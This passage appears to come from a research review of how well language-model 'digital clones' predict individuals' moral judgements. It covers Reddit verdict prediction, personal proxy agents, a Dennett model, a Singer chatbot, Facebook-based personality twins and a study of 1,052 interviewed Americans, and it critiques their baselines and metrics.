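GPT-4o scored 72.2 with other people's comments, so most of SOLAR's 78.1 needs no knowledge of the person. Of the 5.9-point difference, 2.8 points came from using random comments by the right person. Choosing that person's comments on similar situations added 1.8 points, and choosing them by values added another 1.3. The 5.9 points may overstate the benefit of knowing the person, because other people's comments could have lowered GPT-4o's score, and Lee and Goldwasser report no run in which GPT-4o saw only the new situation.

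The fine-tuned models scored below GPT-4o given other people's comments, although they were trained on over a thousand of the person's own verdicts. Some of that shortfall must come from the models being much smaller than GPT-4o and worse at interpreting the stories. The study does not include a model of the same type trained on other people's verdicts, so it is unclear how much the personal training contributed.

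The person's explanations seem to matter more than the bare verdicts. GPT-4o scored 72.9 when given the titles of five similar posts and the person's verdicts on them, hardly better than with strangers' comments. It scored 76.8 when given the person's comments on similar posts. Even the person's comments on unrelated posts helped more than bare verdicts on related ones. This is relevant to the kidney experiments, in which the models saw people's choices but not their reasons. A comment can show that someone excused a poster because the poster's sister had lied to him, and the model can take that reason into account in a new case in which nobody lied.

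However, choosing comments by value adds little to choosing them by topic. Lee and Goldwasser acknowledge that SOLAR beat the next best method by less than one point. That method also searched by topic, but made sure to include cases in which the person had given the opposite verdict. When the researchers replaced SOLAR's 111 values with psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten standard ones, the score fell to 75.8, lower than with the plain comments. They also didn't ask the eight users whether the recorded trade-offs were right, so the values describe how a language model read the comments and may not be the users' own reasons.

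### Lenient judges

The two lenient users called a poster's behaviour unacceptable in 269 of 3,520 verdicts, or 7.6%. For them, always answering "acceptable" is right 92% of the time but has a macro F1 of only 48. Most fine-tuned models barely beat that macro F1, with scores of 48 to 56, and the best reached 59.3.

Lee and Goldwasser interpret the drop of 11 to 17 points from the overall scores as a sign that the fine-tuned models had learned superficial associations. But some of the drop comes from how macro F1 is calculated. A model that correctly predicts 70% of a person's condemnations and wrongly predicts condemnation in 10% of the cases the person accepts would score 81 if the person condemns 34% of posters, but 71 if the person condemns 7.6%, because its false condemnations would then outnumber its correct ones. The fine-tuned models also had only about 80 condemnations per lenient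 user to learn from.

GPT-4o's score for these two people rose from 64.5 with strangers' comments to 73.3 with their own random comments. Better-chosen comments added almost nothing, which suggests that GPT-4o had mainly learned how lenient they were. If the overall score is a plain average over the eight people, as the description of the results implies, the average for the other six rose from 74.7 with strangers' comments to 75.6 with their own random comments, 78.1 with comments on similar cases and 79.7 with SOLAR. Random comments hardly helped for these six, whose verdicts were less lopsided, and relevant comments produced most of the gain.

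A general tendency, such as leniency, also explains part of the gain from personalisation in *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026). The study used about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for the moral values each tweet expressed, such as care, fairness or loyalty. The annotators did not judge whether anyone had acted wrongly. A model with no information about the annotators predicted their individual labels with a macro F1 of 62.6. The score rose to 66.8 when the model learned how inclined each annotator was to use each label, and to 72.8 when it also learned how each annotator read particular kinds of text. Simple counts of how often each annotator had used each label worked about as well as the learned tendencies, so only about six of the ten points gained required a more detailed model of the person.

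Background facts about a person seem a poor substitute for a record of their past moral judgements. *PluriHarms* (2026) compared people's ratings of how harmful prompts were with 13 of the raters' demographic and psychological traits. The traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, though most of the variation came from differences between the prompts, which no fact about the rater could explain.

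### Controversial situations

As with the kidney choices, a clone is most useful where people disagree, and about 45% of the test verdicts were on controversial posts. On these posts, GPT-4o scored only 52.7 with strangers' comments, close to random guessing. The person's own comments on similar cases raised its score to 55.7, and SOLAR scored 60.6. SOLAR's personal gain was therefore about eight points, larger than its gain on all posts, but its score was still only about ten points above chance.

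The fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model than SOLAR, scored 60.0, only 0.7 points lower. This part of the test had around 2,500 verdicts, so a gap that small could easily be chance. Training on a person's verdicts therefore looks weak on ordinary posts, where GPT-4o's general knowledge of what people condone is enough, and competitive on posts where it isn't.

We can't tell how close 60.6 is to the best possible score, because nobody asked the eight users to judge the same posts again. In the kidney studies, people gave their usual answer to controversial cases about 86 to 90% of the time, but Reddit stories are longer and messier. Lee and Goldwasser checked that values with similar meanings tended to win or lose together in the users' comments. This suggests some coherence, but it doesn't show how often a user would repeat a verdict. Without that figure, we can't calculate normalised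 accuracy or the share of the gap closed.

### What other commenters predict

On this forum, the verdicts other people gave on the same post provide a stronger generic guess. An earlier study, *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022), tested several ways of representing each commenter, mostly based on past comments, using 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 commenters. On posts that the models had not seen in training, accuracy was between 66.5% and 69.6%, below the 71% that comes from always answering "not the asshole". The macro F1 scores, at 53 to 56, were slightly better than guessing. When the training data included other people's verdicts on the same posts, accuracy rose to about 86%.

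Knowledge of the person contributes very little to that 86%. In one test, the models had seen the posts before but not the commenters. One model, given only a new ID number for each commenter, was right 84.3% of the time. The best method that used the commenters' past writing scored 86.0%, only 1.7 points higher.

The model with the meaningless numbers had a macro F1 of 81, higher than SOLAR's 78. The two studies used different commenters and grouped the verdicts differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it makes the missing baseline in Lee and Goldwasser's study a serious gap, because the crowd's verdict on a post may predict a user's verdict better than a thousand of that user's past judgements. Commenters can also read earlier replies before they write, and some may follow them. Their verdicts then partly reflect other people's opinions, which a clone given only the original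 post can't take into account.

Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, used the same 13,000 commenters and varied which past comments the model received. On new posts, the model was 71.4% accurate when given five comments chosen for their similarity to the post, and 67.1% accurate when given five random ones. With thirty similar comments, accuracy fell to 68.8%, presumably because the additional comments were less relevant. Relevance helped, as it did with GPT-4o, but about 70% of all verdicts were "not the asshole", so always giving that answer would have been almost as accurate as the best result.

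Lee and Goldwasser's higher scores may be partly due to the people they chose. Few people have written down and explained 1,782 moral judgements, and anyone who comments that often may have settled into habits that make their verdicts easier to predict. Plepi and colleagues found only a weak correlation, of about 0.2, between how much training data a commenter had supplied and how accurately the models predicted their verdicts, so volume alone is unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-4o is also far more capable than the models in the two larger studies.

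GPT-4o may also have done better because it had been trained on some of the posts and replies, since OpenAI released it in 2024 and they had been public since 2023 or earlier. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which examines language models' own verdicts, used 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 to reduce this risk. Lee and Goldwasser report no such precaution. If GPT-4o had memorized how the crowd judged a post, its score with strangers' comments would rise too, so this problem should affect the gain from using the person's own comments less than the total score. Lee and Goldwasser also split each person's verdicts at random, so some examples in the prompt may have been written after the verdict GPT-4o had to predict, whereas a clone in actual use would have only earlier ones.

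OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since then. A newer model might make better use of a person's comments, but it might also predict the crowd's verdict better from the post alone, so the gain from using those comments could grow or shrink.

### Choosing dilemmas that divide two people

If personal models capture real differences between people, they should predict which questions two particular people will disagree on. Deng and colleagues tested this in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (AAAI 2026). They recruited 200 people online, who each answered yes or no to 300 questions from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. Unlike Reddit commenters, these people didn't choose which cases to judge, and the procedure didn't show them anyone else's answers.

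Deng and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the pooled answers of 120 participants. They then trained a copy of this group model further for each person, using about 200 of that person's answers mixed with some of the pooled data. The group model predicted individuals' answers with 60.2% accuracy. The personal models, or "proxy agents", reached 63.4%, a gain of 3.2 points, though the paper elsewhere gives the average improvement as 2%. The personal models did better than the group model on the most divisive questions and slightly worse on questions where people mostly agreed. The researchers report no retest of the participants, so here too the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

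In the second experiment, they paired participants and selected existing dilemmas on which the two personal models gave opposite answers. The participants disagreed on 43% of these, compared with 37% of the dilemmas selected by a model without personal training. So even when the personal models predicted a disagreement, the two people agreed more often than not. The personal models were better at predicting who would take which side when participants did disagree, getting this right 77% of the time, compared with 48% for the model without personal training.

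These figures also give the accuracy of the individual predictions. Because the two models gave opposite answers, exactly one of them was right whenever the participants agreed, which was 57% of the time. Both were right in 77% of the remaining 43%, or about 33% of all cases:

0.33 + 0.57 ÷ 2 = 0.615

The personal models were therefore right about 62% of the time on the selected dilemmas, close to their accuracy in the first experiment. The same calculation for the untrained model gives 49%, no better than chance.

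Deng and colleagues describe the result as evidence that such models can manipulate people's moral choices. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because nobody tried to change a participant's answer, and revealing an existing disagreement is different from causing it. Someone who wanted to divide a group could use such a model to choose topics for its members to argue about, though based on these numbers, the model would often choose badly.

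### Learning from twenty choices

Most people will never supply thousands of verdicts, so a practical clone would have to learn from far fewer. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) fitted a simple model to each of 450 people, using only 20 choices per person between actions drawn from DailyDilemmas. Twenty choices are too few to work out which of the many differences between two actions mattered to the person. The researchers therefore asked a language model for reasons to prefer each action and condensed those reasons into ten dimensions, including privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. They used only these ten dimensions to model each person's choices.

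It predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points more accurately than a model restricted to ten random combinations of text features. Both models learned from the person's own choices, so the 8.1 points measure the benefit of using sensible dimensions instead of random ones and can't be compared with SOLAR's gain from personalization. The study doesn't report the relevant baseline, a model of what people in general prefer.

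Some participants could also correct the model. After each choice, they saw what it would infer about them, such as a preference for keeping personal matters private, and could confirm or remove the inference. This raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points. Letting people adjust the strength of each inference raised it by 2.3 points. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, so they are an easy way to start a clone for someone with no record of past judgements.

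People's approval of such a model is a less dependable guide to its accuracy. In a parallel study on films, confirming or removing inferences did not improve the predictions, but participants still preferred the resulting description of their tastes. For moral dilemmas, though, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the corrected models were both more accurate and better liked.

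## The Dennett model: what a person's writing reveals

Most people have left years of posts, emails and messages, but few have made 40 choices about kidneys or judged thousands of strangers on Reddit. If a person's writing were enough to build a digital clone, the developer would not have to ask them anything. One of the first attempts used the unusually large body of work of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher best known for his books on consciousness, free will and evolution.

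Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on most of Dennett's philosophical writing, with his cooperation. According to an earlier paper on the project, *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022), the researchers cut the texts into passages of up to about 750 words and trained the model to produce each one from an empty prompt. The model therefore learned to write like Dennett, but its training did not pair questions with his answers, as the training for a clone of an advice columnist would.

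### One real answer among five

The researchers asked Dennett ten questions on topics such as consciousness, God and free will, and he answered each in a short paragraph. They then gave the model the same questions, laid out as an interview with Dennett's reply left blank, and collected four answers to each without picking the best ones. Following a fixed rule, they discarded answers that were too short or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", about a third of the total, and cut the rest to roughly the length of Dennett's own. Participants saw all five answers to each question in random order and guessed which was his.

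| Who guessed | Number of people | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 24% |
| Random guessing | n/a | 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80% of the questions right. Eric Schwitzgebel, who runs the blog, reported in *Results* (2022) that none of the experts got all ten right and only one got nine. The blog readers did nearly as well as the experts, but 57% of them reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett.

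The 51% depends partly on how many machine answers stood beside the real one. Suppose an expert either recognises Dennett's answer for certain or guesses at random among the five. To be right 51% of the time, she has to recognise it on about 39% of the questions:

0.39 + 0.61 ÷ 5 = 0.51

With only one machine answer to compare, the same expert would pick Dennett's own answer about 69% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because real experts can often rule out some answers without recognising the right one. Still, the score depends on the number of machine answers, so we can't read the 51% as the share of Dennett's views that the model got right or wrong.

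### Resembling a person and predicting him

A model's answers can pass for Dennett's without matching his views. For example, he might think that a doctor may lie to a dying patient. If one model argued wittily and well that she may not, using his favourite examples, and another wrote only "Yes, she may," experts would probably pick the first answer as his, although only the second predicts his judgement. To measure prediction, the researchers would have had to identify the position in each of Dennett's answers and count how often the model gave the same one.

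The experts also rated how much each answer resembled something Dennett might say, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("exactly"). His own answers averaged 3.5 and the model's averaged 2.3. These ratings come closer to measuring agreement, but an answer can also get a high rating for stating a view he held forty years ago.

That seems to have happened on the question experts found hardest, whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only five of the 25 experts chose this answer, no more than chance would produce. Eleven chose a machine answer that said some existing robots already have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025) that the experts had good reason. For most of his career, Dennett was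 famous for arguing that a thing has beliefs if we can effectively predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. By that standard, even a chess program has beliefs. He grew more sceptical about AI late in life, but the later work made up a much smaller part of the 15 books and 269 articles in the training data. The machine answer was therefore a wrong prediction of what Dennett would say, although it was arguably more faithful to his books than his own answer was.

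Even Dennett's answer is an imperfect record of his view. He later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still thought of chess computers as very limited agents to which we can attribute beliefs about the position of the pieces. He answered each question only once, and he died in 2024, so nobody can find out how often he would have given the same answer again.

On the question about free will, eleven experts again preferred a machine answer, but this time it passed for Dennett's because it was generic. The answer called the question "huge and complex" and began to distinguish types of freedom, which is a standard move for anyone who, like Dennett, thinks that free will is compatible with a world governed by physical causes. Style can also make scores misleadingly high. One person who took the quiz noticed that the real Dennett called people he knew by their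 first names, while the model used surnames. Someone who relies on that clue can get a high score without considering what any of the answers claim.

None of this tests moral judgement directly, because the questions did not ask whether an act was right or wrong. The closest question, quoted in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, was "Do dogs and chimpanzees feel pain?" The answer affects how we should treat animals, but two people can agree that dogs feel pain and still disagree about experimenting on them.

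### Four answers that disagree

The model's answers to the same question sometimes contradicted one another. On free will, one answer began "Yes, I think we have free will", while another mentioned "what I call the illusion of free will". On robots, one answer was that some already have beliefs, while another included the line "I do not know that anybody is working on this project". When Strasser and colleagues asked the model, in a separate trial, whether Dennett would say that AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness (inner experience), two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. None of the four included what the researchers considered his view, that the term is misleading.

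Contradictions arise because the model draws each word at random from the likely next words, so different runs can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more alike, but Strasser and colleagues found that it also seemed to produce more bland openings, such as "There is no easy answer to this question", which don't predict the person's judgement.

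For moral questions with fixed options, a developer could avoid some of this by ignoring the model's prose and using the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of 60% and the person always says "wrong", a randomly drawn answer will match hers 60% of the time, but the most probable answer will match every time. This helps only if the most probable option is the one she would choose. Drawing several answers at random is still useful because a near-even split can indicate that her writing gave the model little evidence.

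### A moral philosopher's chatbot

One small case involving morality is a chatbot that represents Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher known for his work on animals. Its developer, Sankalpa Ghose, describes building it with Singer and trying it out with him and colleagues in *Is that what I think like?* (2025). Matti Häyry, a philosopher who knows Singer, then interviewed the chatbot about *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long roundworm used in research, and describes the interview in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (2025).

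The chatbot first argued that the harm to the worms was negligible and the possible benefits of research were huge, so the work should go on. Häyry replied that if we can't be certain that worms feel nothing, we should stop doing unpleasant things to them, such as exposing them to smells they try to avoid. The chatbot gradually accepted this. When Häyry asked Singer about the interview, Singer objected that the chatbot had been too lenient, since we don't outlaw bad smells among humans and science needs trade-offs. Both men thought the chatbot sounded much like Singer, except that it avoided confrontation.

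Its first answer was therefore closer to Singer's view than its last. We can't tell from one conversation how often this happens, and the chatbot may have changed its answer because Häyry pressed it, not because of anything in Singer's books. But the case shows that a clone can sound right to people who know the person it imitates and still concede a position that person would defend.

Häyry also raises the possibility that Singer's published work supports more precaution than Singer himself accepts. Even if it does, that only shows what his principles imply. To predict what Singer will say, a clone must also predict when he will not follow his principles, and his published arguments may contain little evidence of that.

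### Facebook posts and personality

Most people write far less than Dennett or Singer, and seldom set out their views systematically. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether everyday writing can predict how a person will answer a questionnaire. The study used posts from 125 Facebook users who had also taken a personality test. Each user had written at least 25 posts, and the average user's posts came to about 870 words in total.

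The researchers put a user's posts into the prompt and asked each model to answer 60 questionnaire statements as that user, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". They did not fine-tune the models. They converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 on five traits: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then measured how far the predicted scores were from the user's real scores. For comparison, they ran the models without any posts and drew scores at random from the distribution in an older survey of more than 130,000 people. The table gives the average error for some of the combinations they report, so lower is better.

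| Trait and model | Random draw from the population | Model without posts | Model with posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Openness, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Agreeableness, GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Agreeableness, Llama 3.1 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.68 |

The posts helped GPT-4 a little but didn't help Gemma. Llama improved greatly, but mainly because its error without them was so large. Mistral, the fourth model, had an error of 0.54 on agreeableness without posts, lower than GPT-4's or Llama's error with posts.

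Di Cursi and colleagues' main baseline is the random draw, which is easy to beat. A random draw is wrong partly because people differ from the average and partly because the draw does too. Always guessing the average removes the second error. If the users' scores followed the same bell curve as the older survey, this would divide the total error by √2, to about 0.48 for openness and 0.53 for agreeableness. Both figures are slightly lower than GPT-4's errors with the posts. The Facebook users scored unusually high on openness, so the estimate for that trait is probably somewhat too low, but GPT-4's advantage over guessing the average looks small at best.

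Predictions were less accurate for people with unusual scores. GPT-4's error on openness averaged 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. A model that predicted fairly high openness for nearly everyone would produce much the same pattern. Across the four models, predictions for people at either end of a trait were often too close to the average. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on agreeableness when it answered the whole questionnaire at once, where the posts improved predictions most for the least agreeable users.

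In another test, the researchers gave the models each user's real trait scores instead of the posts. The models only had to turn those scores into matching answers, such as an extravert's answers for a high extraversion score. GPT-4 did this convincingly for extraversion and neuroticism, including for people with very high or low scores, and less consistently for the other traits. The three smaller models often gave answers closer to the average. A clone built from writing can therefore fail to work out what the person is like, or fail to turn that knowledge into the right answers.

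More text did not reliably help either. The researchers gave GPT-4 increasing amounts of text from each of the six longest collections of posts. The error fell for some people and traits but stayed flat or rose for others. On the longest collection, GPT-4's predictions were steadier than the other models', but they did not improve consistently. Six people are too few to settle whether more text helps. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models are small, and Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may do better.

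The subject of the text may matter more than its length. Zhang and Ma varied the information given to clones in a personality test. Clones given only answers closely relevant to personality did nearly as well as clones given everything known about the person. In one of their datasets, clones given only material about people's memories of the COVID-19 pandemic did worst. Similarly, a thousand messages about train times and football may contain less information about someone's morals than one message explaining why she stopped speaking to her brother.

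### What people don't write down

People write for particular readers. A man may sound forgiving on Facebook, where his colleagues will see it, and much harsher in messages to his sister. A model trained on both learns a mixture of the two tones, and one trained only on the public posts may learn how he wants to appear. Dennett knew that the researchers would compare his answers with a machine's, and Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that this might have influenced Dennett's answers.

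Writers also describe views they don't hold. Strasser and colleagues worried that their model would attribute other philosophers' positions to Dennett, because his books discuss those positions at length. A model could make the same mistake about a woman who explains her father's opinion of divorce to a friend before disagreeing with it.

People may never write down what they take for granted. Hardly anyone writes that it is wrong to steal from a friend, but this omission does little harm because the model has already learned from other people's writing that nearly everyone thinks so. The omission matters more when the assumption is unusual. A woman who grew up in a community where adult children hand over their wages to their parents may see no need to defend the custom in writing. If the model has to predict whether she would blame a son who kept his wages, it has nothing she wrote to draw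 on and will probably give the answer most common in its general training data. Fine-tuning on her writing can make that answer sound like her without making it more likely to match her judgement.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to fine-tune a model on a person's posts, diaries or messages and score it on that person's answers to moral questions it had not seen. Neither the Dennett experiment nor the Facebook study did this. Lee and Goldwasser scored their Reddit models on moral verdicts, but had also trained them on verdicts. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence on whether a clone built from ordinary writing can predict moral judgements. Most people probably imagine this kind of digital clone, and proposals to fine-tune models on patients' messages depend on its ability to make such predictions.

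To run such an experiment, researchers could collect writing that participants produced before the study and ask them the same moral questions twice, some weeks apart. For each participant, they would fine-tune one model on her writing and another on an equal amount of a stranger's. They would then compare how well these two models, the unmodified model and the participant's second answers matched her first answers. Only the verdicts would count, so imitating her style would not raise a model's score. If the model trained on her writing predicted her answers no better than the one trained on the stranger's, it would have learned at most her writing style.

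## Simulations of 1,052 interviewed Americans

People's everyday writing may never touch on the moral questions a clone has to answer, so a developer might do better to ask them directly about their lives. Park and colleagues did this with 1,052 American adults. They built several clones of each participant from different parts of the data and compared the clones' predictions with the participant's own answers. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, so an outdated model can't explain its results, though it might explain many of the earlier ones.

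### Two hours with an AI interviewer

A recruitment firm picked participants to resemble the adult population in age, gender, race, region, education and party, though the final sample was somewhat more educated and more Democratic. In the summer of 2024, each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read questions from a script and used GPT-4o to decide when to ask a follow-up. The script came from the American Voices Project, an earlier national interview study, so the researchers could not tailor it to their own tests. It began with the participant's life story and went on to family, work, health, money, religion, policing, race and politics. Near the end, the interviewer asked what the participant valued most, but no scripted question was about abortion, assisted dying or sexual conduct. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

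The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' lives and opinions. They also played five games for real money, filled in a personality questionnaire and took part in five short experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, and the retest agreement is how closely their two sets of responses matched. Of the 1,458 people who finished the first session, 1,052 completed the second. Those who returned may be more conscientious, and so more consistent, than those who dropped out.

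Each participant had five clones, all prompted rather than fine-tuned. The demographic clone had only the person's age, gender, race, party and political ideology. Another had a short paragraph in which the person described herself. Of the remaining three, one had the interview transcript, one had the survey answers, and one had both.

The researchers compared every survey question with every interview question, first with a language model and then by hand, so that clones could not simply copy answers from the interview. They removed 27 survey questions that also appeared in the interview, such as one about the participant's highest degree, and scored the clones on the other 150. With the overlapping questions left in, the interview clone's accuracy would have been 72.4% instead of 69.4%. For clones whose prompts included survey data, the researchers removed the questions being predicted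 but left in closely related ones. A clone predicting whether a man thinks sex before marriage is wrong could therefore use his answer to the same question about 14- to 16-year-olds.

Several of the researchers have since founded, or hold shares in, companies that simulate human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before they had these ties, but revised the paper afterwards. They registered the comparison between interview and demographic clones in advance, but added the survey and combined clones later.

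### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

The table shows how often each predictor matched the participants' first answers, along with the two ratios defined earlier. The share of the gap closed is measured from the majority baseline.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Clone with a short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.02 |
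| Demographic clone | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Clone with survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Clone with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Clone with both | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants' data | 75.2% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

The combined clone's normalised accuracy of 0.92 looks less impressive given that the majority baseline scored 0.75. The 2024 version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became known for a figure of 85%. That figure is the clones' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reported this correctly, but the technology news site The Decoder reported the figure as plain accuracy.

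Still, the combined clone closed two thirds of the gap. It beat the majority baseline by 13.5 points, which is large compared with most gains from personal data in the earlier studies. Demographic facts added almost nothing, even though they included party and ideology.

The combined clones also captured differences between individuals. For 200 participants, the researchers compared each clone with the same model given no information about anyone. The demographic clones agreed with this generic model on 75% of answers and with the participant on 61%. The combined clones agreed with the generic model on 64% and with the participant on 73%. When a combined clone's answer differed from the generic model's, it matched the participant's 67% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that survey data improved their own clones much less.

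The combined clone's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% when the target was what people said two weeks later, while the demographic clone's hardly changed, at 60.3%. Measured from the demographic clone, the share of the gap that the combined clone closed therefore fell from 65% to 54%. One likely reason is that answers from a single session share a passing mood or a habit, such as avoiding the extreme options. A clone that has some of that day's answers can use this to predict the others, but it helps less in predicting answers from another day. The lower figure is more relevant in practice, because anyone who consults a clone will want to know what the person would say now, not on the day of the survey.

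People's own inconsistency also doesn't account for all of the remaining error. On questions with an ordered scale of answers, the combined clones' answers had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants' answers, while the participants' retest correlation was 0.76. By the square-root rule, even a noise-free predictor could reach only about 0.87. Dividing 0.64 by 0.87 gives about 0.74, an estimate of the correlation between the clones' answers and the stable part of people's opinions. Squaring that gives about 0.55, so the clones captured only a little over half of the stable variation between people.

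Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident each prediction was. For the same 200 participants, the researchers asked the clones for the probability of each possible answer. They scored these probabilities on a scale where 0 means no improvement over always forecasting the proportions in the whole sample, and 1 means perfect prediction. The demographic clones scored 0.03, the interview clones 0.21 and the combined clones 0.28. The probabilities were well calibrated, which means that answers given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. A user could therefore set aside the less certain predictions, at least for questions like these.

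### What an interview contains that a survey does not

Clones built from the interview and clones built from survey answers were almost equally accurate, although the interview took about two hours and the surveys a median of 55 minutes. The interview clones were 4.6 percentage points more accurate on background and work, and 3.6 points more accurate on religion, class and well-being. The survey clones were more accurate on attitudes, by 2.1 points on civil liberties, 2.6 on confidence in institutions, and 3.2 on gender, sexuality and family. Clones built from both were the most accurate in every section.

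To find out where the interview's advantage came from, Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and label whether each interviewee had stated the answer to a survey question, implied it, or done neither. Interviewees had stated 10.5% of the answers and stated or implied 41.4%. For facts and behaviours, such as whether someone has a supervisor, they had stated or implied 70%. For social and moral attitudes, they had stated only 1% and stated or implied 24%.

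Some of the implied answers are close to certain. For example, a man who has been on disability benefit for 17 years is unlikely to have a supervisor. Others are much less certain, such as the view of the death penalty that Opus 5.5 inferred from a statement that one participant was "very liberal or progressive". Most people who describe themselves this way may well share a view of the death penalty, but you can't tell from the statement who doesn't, so a clone that relies on it is again predicting the group's view instead of the person's.

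The participants' manner of speaking made little difference to accuracy. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary that kept the facts but removed the person's phrasing, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.7%. The summaries preserved 91% of the accuracy advantage that interviews had over demographic data.

Much of the interview was also unnecessary for these questions. After the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy was still 67.1%, which preserved 74% of the original lead. An interview of about 25 minutes might therefore keep most of that lead, though the researchers tested samples of long conversations, not actual short interviews.

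### How well the clones predict moral attitudes

Most of the 150 questions don't ask for a moral judgement. The researchers sorted 67 of them under political attitudes and voting, 35 under facts and behaviours, and 18 under self-descriptions, such as how happy people are or which class they belong to. The other 30 are about social and moral attitudes, but they ask for general opinions rather than a verdict on what somebody did in a particular situation. The question about sex before marriage, with answers from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all", is among the closest to a moral verdict. An opinion on whether abortion should be legal is less like one, because someone can think an act is wrong and still oppose banning it.

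The next table gives accuracy for each group of questions. The last column shows how much the combined clone closed the gap between the demographic clone's accuracy and the participants' retest agreement. The figures in that column are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Questions | Demographic | Interview | Survey | Both | Retest | Share of the gap closed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
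| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% | 0.44 |
| Political attitudes and voting | 62% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% | 0.56 |
| Self-descriptions | 45% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% | 0.74 |
| Facts and behaviours | 65% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% | 0.80 |

Personal data helped least with social and moral attitudes. The interview alone raised accuracy on them by four points, closing about 22% of the gap, compared with 75% for facts and behaviours. When accuracy is measured with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, the combined clone closes about 52% of the gap instead of 44%, but social and moral attitudes still come last. The headline accuracy of 72.8% therefore overstates how well these clones predict moral views.

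Inconsistent answers from the participants don't explain this, because they repeated their answers about as often on moral questions as on political ones. They were especially consistent on some moral topics. The average correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.90 both for 13 questions on sex, sexuality and abortion and for five on suicide, compared with 0.81 for all 131 questions in that analysis. In the study of trolley-style dilemmas, the figure was 0.66 after about a week. The two studies used different kinds of correlation, and the kind used here tends to be higher, but part of the difference is probably real. Most adults have had years to form an opinion about abortion, while few have ever considered a trolley-style dilemma. Clones may therefore be better at predicting people's views on familiar moral controversies than their answers to invented dilemmas, because those views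 are more settled.

The survey clone predicted moral attitudes better than the interview clone did, and this seems to be largely because its prompt contained the person's answers to similar questions. That is a fair way to predict a missing answer in a questionnaire, but it is less informative about a moral question unlike any the person has answered before.

### Why the fine-tuned model took a different test

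A fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy in the study, 75.2%. Park and colleagues trained it on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone. This training gave it an advantage over the other models. Unlike the Opus 5.5 clones, it received other participants' interviews and surveys together with their answers to the same questions it was tested on.

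The model could learn, for example, which remarks about religion go with answering "always wrong" to the question about sex before marriage, and which go with "almost always wrong". Pooled training had a similar benefit in the kidney experiments, although the model there received no information about the person choosing.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 69.0% with the same interviews and surveys, so the training added about six points. But when Qwen was fine-tuned with demographic facts alone, it scored 62.2%. Other people's answers therefore helped mainly when the model could connect them to detailed information about the individual.

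Much simpler programs can use the same advantage. The researchers trained a set of decision trees for each question, using people's demographics and their answers to the other questions. With training data from about 840 participants, the trees were right 72.6% of the time, practically the same as the combined Opus 5.5 clone. With 200 participants they scored 69.8%, about the same as the interview clone, and with 25 they scored 57.6%, worse than always guessing the most common answer.

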